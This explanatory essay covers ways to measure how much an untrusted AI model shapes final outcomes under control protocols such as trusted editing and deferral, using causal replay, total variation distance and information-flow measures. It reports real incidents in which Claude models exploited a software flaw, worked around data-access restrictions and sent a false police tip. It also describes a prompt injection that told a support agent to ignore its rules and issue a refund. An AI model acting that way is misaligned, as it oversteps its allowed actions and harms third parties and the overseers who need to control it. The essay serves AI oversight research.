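# Measuring how much an untrusted AI model influences final outcomes

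## The setting and the question

An AI model is untrusted if its overseers cannot rule out that it would act against their wishes. It may in fact behave well, but nobody can show that it will. People who want to use such a model's abilities often let it do part of a task, then have a person or a trusted model decide what to do with its work. A trusted model is one that its overseers are confident will not act against them, and it is usually weaker than the untrusted model. Measuring the untrusted model's influence means finding how much of the final outcome is due to it.

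An untrusted model's contribution is what it supplies to one decision, such as a draft or a choice among options. The outcome is the result that matters once every model and person has acted. If an untrusted model drafts a reply to a customer's complaint and an employee rewrites it before sending it, the draft is the contribution. The outcome might be the text the customer reads or, more coarsely, whether the customer gets a refund.

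Overseers can have the two models work together in several ways. In trusted editing, a trusted model revises the untrusted model's draft before anyone uses it. In deferral, the trusted model makes some decisions instead of the untrusted one. Resampling means drawing several answers and keeping one. Each method affects how much of the untrusted model's work reaches the final outcome.

The question is already practical. On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes how its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data access, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

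### Interventions and counterfactuals

Calling an impact minimal involves a comparison with what would have happened if the model had acted differently. The usual tool for such comparisons is the structural causal model, a formalism associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It lists the variables of interest, gives each one an equation that fixes its value from the variables that directly cause it, and adds noise terms for everything left out. For the setting here, three variables are enough:

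- context: X = f(U₁)
- contribution: C = g(X, U₂)
- outcome: Y = h(X, C, U₃)

The context X is the task together with whatever else the models and people can see. The untrusted model turns it into a contribution C. The function h represents everything that happens afterwards, including any editing by a trusted model and any decision by a person. U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the noise terms, which matter because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one context can lead to many contributions. The diagram of this setup has arrows from context to contribution, from contribution to outcome, and directly from context to outcome.

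Because of that last arrow, simply watching the system can mislead. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and hard tasks fail 40% of the time while easy ones fail 10% of the time. The untrusted model attaches a warning to 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones, but everybody ignores the warnings, so they have no effect. Tasks with a warning will still fail 34% of the time and tasks without one 16%, because hard tasks are more likely both to get a warning and to fail.

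An intervention removes the confusion. The operation do(C = c) replaces the equation for the contribution C with C = c and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the example, the failure rate is 25% whether a warning is forced onto every task or onto none. The function h must stay in place and run again, because a trusted editor or a person may respond differently to a different contribution, and those responses are part of the effect.

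Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies this to AI agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of steps with software tools. In one of Shah's cases, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, issues it, and sends the customer a courteous closing message. It would be a mistake to blame the step that issues the money, because it follows mechanically from the decision one step earlier. Asking a language model to read the transcript and identify the responsible step doesn't help much either. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark called Who&When. Shah's method changes one step, runs the agent forward from there many times, and records how often things go wrong. Because the agent is partly random, this gives a distribution of outcomes rather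 than a single one.

Running forward from a changed step also redraws every later random step, so an early step unrelated to the failure can seem to matter merely because the agent got a second chance at the step that caused it. Shah handles this by looking for the last step at which a fresh decision still makes a detectable difference. The method found the right step in a small synthetic model where Shah had planted the cause. This is a sensible check, but such a model is very different from a deployed system with irreversible side effects.

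Interventions show what tends to happen when the contribution is different, whereas a counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. We compute a counterfactual by inferring from the record of the case what the noise terms probably were, changing the contribution to its alternative value, and working out the outcome with the same noise. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated sepsis patient whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat together, unsuccessfully. It estimates that the treatment would have succeeded with 82% likelihood if, at the tenth step, the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the total counterfactual effect of the override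 is 0.82, which is the expected outcome under the alternative action minus the actual outcome. Nearly half of that effect comes through changes in what the clinician and the AI would have done afterward, and the rest through changes in the patient's condition.

The 82% figure depends on assumptions that no amount of data from the simulated ward could confirm. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit the same observations exactly and still imply different counterfactuals. They get a definite answer by assuming that the noise terms are independent of one another and affect the variables in an orderly way. Anyone who claims that an untrusted model changed a particular outcome needs assumptions of the same kind.

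### Baselines and total variation distance

A comparison also needs a baseline to stand in for the untrusted model's contribution. Reasonable choices include the answer the trusted model would have given by itself, the answer of an unaided person, or no contribution at all. Shah's list of interventions includes both swapping in another model and resampling a step from the same one, which amount to different baselines. The trusted model's own answer is the natural choice when the trusted model would do the job if the untrusted one were unavailable.

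This example has one decision with four possible answers, of which only D is harmful. The context stays the same throughout, and the chosen model's answer takes effect unchanged, so the model's contribution is the same as the outcome.

| Answer | Trusted model (baseline) | Untrusted model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.15 | +0.051 |
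| D (harmful) | 0.001 | 0.05 | +0.049 |

Total variation distance puts a single number on the gap between the two columns. It is the largest difference that two distributions give to the probability of any one event, where an event can be a single answer or any group of answers. For distributions P and Q over a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

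Here that is ½ × (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.051 + 0.049) = 0.5. The event that achieves the maximum is "anything other than A", which has probability 0.80 under the untrusted model and 0.30 under the trusted one. The measure runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It also determines how well someone can guess which model gave an answer. Suppose a fair coin decides which model answers, and someone who knows this sees a single answer. Their best strategy is to guess "trusted" if the answer is A and "untrusted" otherwise, which will be right 75% of the time. If the distance were 0, no strategy would be right more than 50% of the time.

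The value 0.5 is the minimum share of outcomes that the untrusted model changes. Suppose both models are given the same decision, so that we can see whether swapping them would change the result. If their answers match as often as the two columns allow, the swap changes the result in half of all cases. If the models answer independently, it does so in about 72.5% of cases. The columns are even compatible with the swap changing the result every time. The true share depends on how the noise behind the two answers is related, and Triantafyllou and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their patient.

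The distance also has to be measured within similar contexts. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of decision. The trusted model always answers A on the first kind and B on the second, and the untrusted model does the reverse. Over all decisions pooled together, both models answer A half the time, so the distance between their distributions is 0. Within each kind of decision, the distance is 1, and using the untrusted model instead of the trusted one changes every outcome.

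The choice of baseline matters more than it may seem. If we replace the trusted model in the table with a blind guess that gives each answer probability 0.25, the distance from the untrusted model falls from 0.5 to 0.35, which is perhaps a modest change. But harm now has probability 0.25 under the baseline and 0.05 under the untrusted model, so the untrusted model, whose behaviour hasn't changed, now makes harm five times *less* likely than the baseline does.

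### Influence and harm

The probability of harm is 0.05, which is 50 times the trusted baseline of 0.001. Over a hundred independent decisions, the chance of at least one harmful answer rises from about 9.5% to about 99.4%. Yet the harmful answer, D, accounts for only 0.049 of the distance of 0.5. Most of the influence arises because the untrusted model tends to choose B where the trusted model tends to choose A, and nothing in the example makes that bad. B may well be the better answer, and an untrusted model with no influence would be safe but useless.

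Two variations further show that more influence doesn't necessarily mean more harm. An untrusted model with probabilities 0.20, 0.70, 0.099 and 0.001 is also at distance 0.5 from the baseline, but it adds no harm. One with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 is at a distance of only 0.049, but it makes harm 50 times as likely. The absolute increase in the probability of harm cannot exceed the total variation distance, but for rare disasters that limit can be far too high to be reassuring. Other measures, such as KL divergence (an average log-ratio of probabilities) and the maximum ratio (the largest factor by which any outcome becomes likelier), treat rare outcomes differently.

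One could instead define the outcome as whether the answer was harmful. The original distance of 0.5 then drops to 0.049, because the shift from A to B is no longer recorded. This is a legitimate choice, but it requires the overseers to know in advance which answers are harmful, and they often use a more capable model because they cannot judge every answer themselves. Measuring influence over the full set of answers does not require this knowledge. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise treat measuring harm, assigning responsibility and identifying causes as separate uses of counterfactual reasoning.

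### Exercised and available influence

The figure of 0.5 is the untrusted model's exercised influence, which is how much its ordinary behaviour changed the outcome compared with the baseline. Its available influence is how much it could change the outcome if it tried. In the example, the model's answer directly determines the outcome, so a model trying to cause harm could answer D every time. The distance between that behaviour and the baseline is 0.999, which is the available influence. A model that copied the trusted model's probabilities exactly would have the same available influence but an exercised influence of 0.

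One of the incidents from Anthropic's investigation shows how exercised and available influence can differ. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it marked as spam in the site's records; nobody had forwarded it to them. If the outcome is the course of the murder inquiry, the exercised influence was apparently zero, but the available influence may have been greater, because a more plausible tip might have got past the spam filter.

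The distinction between exercised and available influence is awkward for overseers. Past records are evidence about the influence a model has exercised, but overseers worry that an untrusted model might one day behave differently. Its available influence depends on what the rest of the system would let through, including contributions nobody has seen yet.

### What an "influence budget" limits

If influence can be measured, overseers might want to cap it. An obvious name for the cap is "influence budget", though the term has no settled definition. *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents from malicious text in emails and webpages, measures its influence budget in bits. Its planning model never receives the untrusted text. It gets only answers about the text from a fixed list, such as yes or no, and each answer uses some of the budget. A second budget covers signals such as failed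 queries. Together, the two budgets limit how many courses of action an attacker can choose among. If they total ten bits, the limit is 1,024. This is a cap on available influence, because it limits what untrusted data could do.

Other papers treat the budget as a resource for the influencer to use. *Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game in which each player divides a fixed influence budget among the members of a social network to pull their opinions towards the player's own. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) gives two rival campaigners equal budgets, and each unit lets a campaigner send one message to one language model, so a larger budget means a stronger campaign. The "individual-autonomy budget" in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) is closer to a safety limit. It restricts the security distance between any two actions within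 a single agent's reach, including actions the agent could acquire by influencing other agents.

Here an influence budget means a limit on the total influence an untrusted model may have over a set of decisions. A complete definition must specify the measure, the baseline, whether the limit applies to exercised or available influence, and a rule for combining influence across decisions. Adding the distances for ten decisions like the one in the table would use up 5 units of the budget, but the total variation distance between the two models' joint answers to all ten cannot exceed 1.

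## Influence as the difference a contribution makes

The simplest way to measure exercised influence is to subtract. Choose an outcome Y that is a number, for instance 1 if a task ends in harm and 0 if it doesn't. In a context x, the influence of a contribution c compared with a baseline b is

E[Y | do(C = c), X = x] − E[Y | do(C = b), X = x]

Here E is the expected outcome, averaged over everything that stays random once we fix the context and the contribution, such as a trusted editor's changes. If tasks like this one end in harm 5% of the time with the contribution and 0.1% of the time with the baseline, the influence is 0.049. The influence is negative if the contribution makes harm less likely. To measure the influence of the model rather than of one draft, an overseer can average this difference over all the drafts the model might produce in that context.

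### Four baselines

The result depends heavily on b. Suppose an employee who works from an untrusted model's draft resolves a certain complaint 70% of the time. The table uses invented numbers to compare that draft with four baselines.

| Baseline | Chance of resolving the complaint with the baseline | Influence of the actual draft |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted model's draft | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| No draft | 0.75 | −0.05 |
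| A typical draft from the same untrusted model | 0.70 | 0 |
| The best available draft | 0.90 | −0.20 |

So the draft helped, hurt slightly, made no difference, or hurt a lot, depending on the comparison. (Having no draft can be better than having the trusted model's draft because an employee without one may read the complaint more carefully.) These figures are all correct, but they measure different things.

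Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, define an event's contribution as the value of the whole run minus the run's value when the event is replaced by nothing. This makes sense when "nothing" is a realistic option, as it is for the employee. But Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, avoids deleting steps because that puts the rest of the system in conditions that would not normally occur. For example, an editing model that receives an empty draft might return an error, and the measured difference would mostly reflect that error.

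To find out whether a contribution was unusual, it is better to compare it with a typical one. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) compares an agent's action with the average of four sampled alternatives. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2023) replaces a cause's value with one drawn at random from its distribution among similar cases, so whatever depends on the cause receives only noise.

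Comparing a model's contribution with the best available one gives what economists call regret. No contribution can do better than zero on this measure, and the result depends on which alternatives the analyst thought to include. A model can also have high regret because of facts it could not have known. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, describes a simulated agent handling a $24.99 order. The payment had settled, but the message reporting this never reached the system the agent was checking. The best action would have been to ship immediately, which would have left the merchant $28.00 better off, so the agent's regret is $28.00. Yet the same agent handles the order perfectly once Sharma repairs the faults in message delivery, so its decision is a poor explanation of the loss.

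The trusted model's answer is still the natural baseline for overseers deciding whether to use an untrusted model, but almost any untrusted model will look helpful compared with a bad enough trusted model.

### Replacement tests and redraw tests

A replacement test replaces the contribution with the baseline and compares outcomes. A redraw test samples the contribution again from the same model, which in effect uses a typical contribution as the baseline. The redraw test is convenient because it needs no second model.

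Redrawing cannot measure the influence of a model that always makes the same contribution. Suppose the untrusted model in the example with four possible answers, of which only D is harmful, now answers D every time. Redrawing its answer produces D again, so the measured influence is zero. Replacing it with the trusted model, which answers D with probability 0.001, lowers the probability of harm from 1 to 0.001, so the influence is 0.999. Mahale shows that redrawing also gives zero for any step "that has stopped deciding", and recommends reading a zero alongside the rate at which redrawing changed the action. If that rate is also zero, the result doesn't show whether the step has influence. For this reason, Sharma, whose agents are all deterministic, substitutes actions instead of redrawing them.

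The redraw test has a related problem with less predictable models. The original untrusted model in the example answers D 5% of the time. When it does, the test gives an influence on harm of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, and otherwise it gives 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. The average is 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0. It would be zero for any model, because a model's contributions are on average typical of that model. Adding up redraw scores over many decisions therefore can't show that a model is consistently more harmful than the alternative. The replacement test, by contrast, gives an average of 0.049.

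Redrawing is still useful for finding out whether a bad outcome was a fluke, or when in a long run the outcome could have gone differently.

### Causal Agent Replay

Finding that point is the purpose of Causal Agent Replay, the method Shah published in June 2026. It models a run as a causal chain in which the agent sees a state, draws an action, receives a result from a tool, and so on until the run gets a score between 0 and 1. The method has five interventions:

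- redraw an action from the same model
- force a particular action
- change what a tool returned
- edit the history the agent sees
- switch to another model from that step onward

Forcing the trusted model's action tests the effect of replacing one step, while switching models also replaces every later contribution. Shah's method of assigning blame instead redraws one step, keeps all earlier actions unchanged, and compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded run.

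Redrawing one step also redraws every later random step, and a small example from Mahale shows how misleading this can be. A run has four steps. The first and third are coin flips that affect nothing. The second, retrieval, returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth, execution, copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved and executed values. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

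| Step redrawn | Fall from the recorded outcome | Fall with later randomness held fixed | Fall compared with rerunning the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant coin flip | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Irrelevant coin flip | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Redrawing the opening coin flip also redraws the retrieval, so the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same effect, so no threshold on effect size could separate the irrelevant coin flip from the decisive retrieval.

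Shah's remedy is the "point of commitment" rule, which blames the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In Mahale's example, the execution step has some randomness of its own, and the rule picked it in all 60 simulated runs. Choosing the step with the largest effect while holding later randomness fixed picked the retrieval step in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong, because Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable, while the other method identifies the step whose own action made the difference. Another weakness of Shah's rule is that running more replays can move the blame to a later step with a tiny effect, because more replays make smaller effects statistically detectable.

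Holding the later randomness fixed can also fail. In about one run in ten, the execution step reverses the retrieved value. The average of a value and its reverse is always 0.5, so the retrieval appears to have no effect, although it affects the outcome by two routes that cancel out.

A simpler remedy is to rerun the original action too. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ask a model to propose one replacement action for a failed run in a simulated retailer's back office. They restore the state before that step, apply the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They repeat the procedure with the agent's original action as a "paired placebo" and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. Later steps are random in both sets of runs, so their effect cancels on average. The last column of the table applies this method to Mahale's example, and there both irrelevant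 steps score zero and the retrieval scores highest. The method also matches the subtraction at the start of this section, whose left-hand term is an expected outcome and not a recorded one.

Using a placebo can greatly change the measured effect of a correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. In one case, a model's proposed correction led to no successes in five attempts, while the original action led to three. Compared with the recorded failure, the correction would have seemed to have no effect, but it made things worse.

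Shah tested the rule on a synthetic model with three steps, in which the middle step was the planted cause. Redrawing the last step had no significant effect. A separate test with two jointly responsible steps used Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that these two synthetic tests are the method's only validation.

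### Asking a language model to find the faulty step

Having a language model read the transcript and name the step that went wrong would take much less compute. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark. According to *FALAT* (2026), the benchmark consists of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step.

The 14% figure is now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the benchmark's shorter runs (nine steps on average). On the longer runs (29 steps on average), the best model was Claude Opus 4.8, with 39%. All the paper's scores on the longer runs are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 runs were tested, so small gaps between models mean little.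 *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% on the shorter runs and 33% on the longer ones, using a specialised procedure built around the much older GPT-4o. On another set of failed runs, *CatchBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed the decisive step about half the time.

A higher score may not always mean better causal judgement. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a set of runs with artificially inserted errors, where picking the last step with visible reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

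Some failures may also have no single decisive step to label. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In the others, the agent had usually stopped before finishing, and no single action had put the goal out of reach. On the 66 confirmed cases, naming the last step as the decisive one did little better than chance. Canale and Soulis also found that GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth among 13 models at choosing a replacement action that repaired the run, but would have ranked first if they had scored agreement with the other models about where the run went wrong.

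### The cost of replay

Replay measures the effect directly, but rare harms make it expensive. Suppose that in the four-answer example the trusted model makes 80% of decisions and the untrusted model makes the other 20%, with chance deciding which. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.08%, compared with 0.1% for the trusted model alone. The usual approximation for the number of replays needed in each arm is

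n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The answer is about 950 replays per arm, or 1,900 in total. Since we would expect about ten harmful outcomes in one arm and one in the other, the approximation is rough.

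The number of replays needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. For a single context, telling 5% from 0.1% takes about 160 replays per arm, whereas telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500. Pooling replays from many contexts takes fewer replays than testing each context separately, but an average over contexts can hide a model that helps in most of them and does harm in a few.

Even a large number of replays can leave individual effects uncertain. Zhang ran 27,520 continuations from 172 points in a text-based game of household tasks, in two independent batches that each had 16 continuations for each of five actions at every point. The effects measured in the two batches had a correlation of 0.736, but the correlation between their rankings of the 172 points was only 0.330. In the second batch, just 3 of the 172 effects had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The outcome was ordinary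 success or failure, which is far easier to measure than a rare disaster.

### Single cases

Even unlimited replays would give only averages. Suppose harm follows half of the time with the untrusted model's contribution and half of the time with the baseline. A hidden coin flip might decide the outcome regardless of the contribution, so swapping contributions would never change it. Or the model's contribution might lead to harm only on heads and the baseline only on tails, so swapping would change the outcome every time. Every experiment would show harm 50% of the time with each contribution in both scenarios, because nobody can observe the same case with both contributions and the same coin flip.

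Under the definition in Díaz, a variable has causal influence if changing it would change the outcome in at least some cases. The contribution therefore has no influence in the first story and a great deal in the second, though the average difference is zero in both.

Pearl's method for single cases infers the noise from the record and then reuses it. This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the record may be compatible with a set of noise values, as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) acknowledges. A replay could use the same random numbers in both branches, but for language models this introduces an arbitrary choice. The software picks each word by laying the probabilities of all words end to end and taking the word where a random number falls. Once the two branches have different histories, the same number can land on different words. Mahale found that agreement between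 branches collapses if the software first sorts the words by probability. Sorting doesn't change how likely any word is, so the answer to "what would have happened?" can depend on a programming choice that is invisible in the model's behaviour.

Average harm rates are sometimes nearly enough to tell whether an untrusted contribution made the difference in a particular case. If harm has occurred after the contribution, the probability that the baseline would have avoided it is at least (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, whatever the noise is like. With harm rates of 5% for the untrusted contribution and 0.1% for the baseline, this bound is 98%. In the coin-flip example it is zero, so it doesn't help. The bound is more useful for disasters that the trusted model would almost never cause, provided overseers know both rates for the context in question.

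### Side effects and inexact replays

Measuring influence this way requires running the system again. With real tools, replaying Shah's refund agent 950 times could issue 950 refunds. Shah used simulated tools and left real side effects out of scope. Simulated tools make replay safe, but they return only what their programmer anticipated, which may not include how a bank or an angry customer would react. Liu and Li add that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit a comparison, because a text record of the run is not enough to reconstruct them.

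Replays can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and let a fixed script continue. In all 24 states tested, the restored copies had matching digital fingerprints and behaved identically to one another. Yet they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, and saving it removed every divergence. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, as would checking the final grade, which was the same throughout.

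Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to replay 71 archived failures from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reproduced 42 faithfully, or 68 when they reset the random number generator before every interaction. Most of that gap came from harmless differences in printed text, and comparing only the databases and test results reduced it from 26 runs to 4. But in one pair of replays that had passed every check, the same request got the same response and still wrote different data to the database. An agent that later read those data could act differently for reasons unrelated to the contribution being tested.

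If both arms of a comparison start from the same restored copy, the difference between them is valid for that copy, even though the copy may differ from the situation the untrusted model actually faced. Canale and Soulis checked that every observation in a restored run matched the original byte for byte, which was possible because their environment was deterministic. Such a check is rarely possible outside a simulator.

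### Randomising contributions in live use

The alternative is to run the experiment on real tasks as they arrive. For each task, the overseers obtain a draft from each model, choose one at random, and let everything else proceed as usual. They compare the average outcome of tasks that used one model's draft with the average outcome of tasks that used the other's. Because the choice is random, hard tasks are equally likely to fall in either group.

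Social scientists have long used a similar design to study discrimination. Díaz describes audit studies in which researchers send employers job applications and randomly vary details such as the applicant's name. The researchers change only the information the employer receives, not anyone's race. An overseer can likewise randomise which draft the employee sees without changing the untrusted model.

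Live randomisation needs no snapshots or simulated tools, and it captures how real people respond. But in the earlier calculation, the arm with the untrusted model would produce about ten real harmful outcomes before the difference became clear. Work in the other arm may be worse because that arm uses the trusted model throughout. Drafts can also have lasting effects, for example by changing what a customer writes next. In that case, it is better to randomise by customer than by message.

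This kind of trial measures only exercised influence, and it can miss rare harms. For example, 950 decisions with no harmful outcomes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of about 0.3%.

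## Influence as the range of outcomes a model could bring about

To measure an untrusted model's available influence, overseers need to know which outcomes it could bring about by choosing its contribution carefully. Computer-security researchers have spent decades studying a very similar problem, in which an attacker chooses what data to send to a program.

### Taint tracking

Their simplest tool is taint tracking. Software marks all data from an untrusted source, such as a network connection, as tainted, along with any value the program computes from that data. If a tainted value reaches a sensitive place, such as the memory address that determines which instruction runs next, the software raises an alarm.

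The method marks each value as either tainted or not, so it can't distinguish slight influence from complete control. This leads to false alarms. Suppose a server uses a number in each incoming request to choose which of its own 16 functions should handle the request. The sender helps determine where the program continues, so the method raises an alarm, even though the sender can only choose among functions that the programmers meant to offer.

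Taint tracking also misses influence. If a program sets y to 1 when a tainted input is 1 and to 0 when it is 0, y always matches the input. But the program never copied the input, so software that follows only copying and arithmetic leaves y unmarked. Following branches as well solves only part of the problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a gap in CaMeL, a defence for AI agents that uses similar marks to protect secrets. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a flag starts out true, and the program sets it to false only if a customer's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag when that instruction runs. If the balance is high, the instruction never runs, so the flag stays unmarked even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

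Nobody can trace precisely which words of a language model's input shaped which words of its output. FIDES, the system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), therefore cautiously gives a model's answer the marks of everything the model read. This makes taint tracking useless for measuring influence in trusted editing, because the trusted model reads the untrusted draft. Every edited reply counts as tainted, whether the editor rewrote the whole draft or only corrected a comma.

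### Counting the reachable values

Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, replaced the mark with a number. They hold everything except the untrusted input fixed and count the values that the output can take as that input varies:

influence = log₂ (number of values the untrusted input can produce)

Two possible values count as 1 bit of influence, and each doubling adds another bit. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number from the network, and a range check replaces anything above 15 with 0. The result has 16 possible values, so the influence is 4 bits. Without the check it would be 32 bits, but taint tracking would mark the result in both cases. If the program instead outputs 32 zeros for an even number and 32 ones for an odd number, the sender can change all 32 bits of the output, but the output has only two possible values, so the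 influence is 1 bit.

Newsome and his co-authors tested the measure on alarms that taint tracking had raised in real programs, including servers vulnerable to the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms. Trying every input would have taken too long, so they used automated solvers to count or estimate the possible outputs. The untrusted input had far more influence in the attacks than in the legitimate cases, so the measure could separate attacks from false alarms. But a small set of reachable values doesn't guarantee safety, because one of them may be harmful.

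The four-answer example, in which only D is harmful, has the same problem. The untrusted model can produce any of the four answers, so its influence is 2 bits, and it would still be 2 bits if D were harmless. A filter that blocks any one answer would lower the influence to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, but only blocking D would remove the danger.

If the outcomes are numbers with a meaningful scale, an overseer can measure the distance between the extremes instead of counting the outcomes. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban compare the two approaches in *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis*, using a toy landing alarm for aircraft that computes a risk level from 0 to 3. The pilot's angle of approach is either good or bad, and the speed is low, medium or high. Changing the angle can produce at most two risk levels at any given speed, but it can move the risk from 0 to 3. Changing the speed can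 produce three levels, but only between 0 and 2. So speed has more influence by count, but angle has more by distance. Distance is closer to what overseers care about, but they can use it only if they can already rank the outcomes by how bad they are.

Counting also becomes harder when part of the system is a language model or a person. Newsome's method requires an exact description of what the program does with its input, and nobody has a usable one for an employee who edits drafts. Overseers can try many contributions and count the outcomes, but this gives only a lower bound. If a thousand drafts lead to three different refund decisions, the influence is at least 1.58 bits, but it could be higher because an untried draft might lead to a fourth decision.

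### Contamination and suppression

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure influence by how much the output reveals about the untrusted input. They call this contamination. In the notation used for the untrusted model, with context X, contribution C and outcome Y, it is the conditional mutual information

I(C; Y | X) = H(C | X) − H(C | X, Y)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much seeing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the contribution for someone who already knows the context. If the contribution is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the outcome reveals which, the contamination is 1 bit. In the four-answer example, the outcome is the model's answer, so the contamination equals the entropy of the model's answers, which is about 1.53 bits for probabilities of 0.20, 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05.

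Clarkson and Schneider's second measure, suppression, is the amount of correct information that the output fails to convey. They use three one-line programs to show that the two measures can differ. Each program is supposed to output a trusted input t. In the table, t, the untrusted input u and the random noise n are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The operation "xor" gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ.

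| Program | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| output the pair (t, u) | 1 bit | 0 |
| output t xor n | 0 | 1 bit |
| output t xor u | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The pair contains everything the reader needs, plus something untrusted that the reader could ignore. Adding random noise destroys the correct answer without involving any untrusted party. The last program is contaminated, because someone who already knows t can work out u from the output. It also suppresses information, because the output tells someone who doesn't know t nothing about it. An untrusted model contaminates a complete summary of a complaint if it adds an irrelevant compliment, and suppresses something important if it leaves out that the company charged the customer twice.

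Ordinary errors can suppress as much information as attacks do. Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that should add up ten numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a programming mistake leaves out one number, the total loses 1 bit of information about the correct sum. If the mistake instead adds an eleventh number, also 0 or 1 with equal probability, that an attacker may have written, the loss is about 0.93 bits. This loss is slightly smaller because a total of 0 is possible only if the correct sum is 0.

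Clarkson and Schneider isolate the attacker's part by taking the difference between the most and the least suppression the attacker could cause. In one of their programs, random noise always destroys one bit of a two-bit message, and an attacker can destroy the other. The total suppression therefore ranges from 1 to 2 bits, and the attacker controls 1 bit of it. This difference is close to a measure of available influence over accuracy. The journal version, *Quantification of integrity* (2014), has separate measures for suppression in communication channels and in programs. The program measure covers any task with a defined correct output.

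That requirement is a serious limitation for overseers who use an untrusted model because they can't work out the correct output themselves. Suppression also excludes any error that a reader could undo by knowing the model's pattern of errors. If a model always swaps "approve" and "refuse", a reader who takes its answers at face value will get every decision wrong. The model still suppresses nothing, because a reader who knew about the swap could recover every correct answer.

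### Repeated decisions

Total contamination over several runs can be less than the sum of the amounts measured for each run separately. In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, an attacker picks a secret number at the start, and a user chooses which of its binary digits each run reveals. The user first asks for the last digit, which gives 1 bit of contamination. The user then asks for the last two digits, which by itself would give 2 bits. The total is 2 bits, not 3, because the user already knew the last digit. Clarkson and Schneider get the right total by updating the user's probabilities after each run. Adding the separate figures gives an upper limit.

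This reduction depends on the untrusted input staying the same. If the untrusted model writes a new, independent draft for each decision, the bits from each draft can add up in full. If a company reuses one of the model's drafts for a thousand customers, the information in the draft counts only once, even though a mistake in it reaches all of them.

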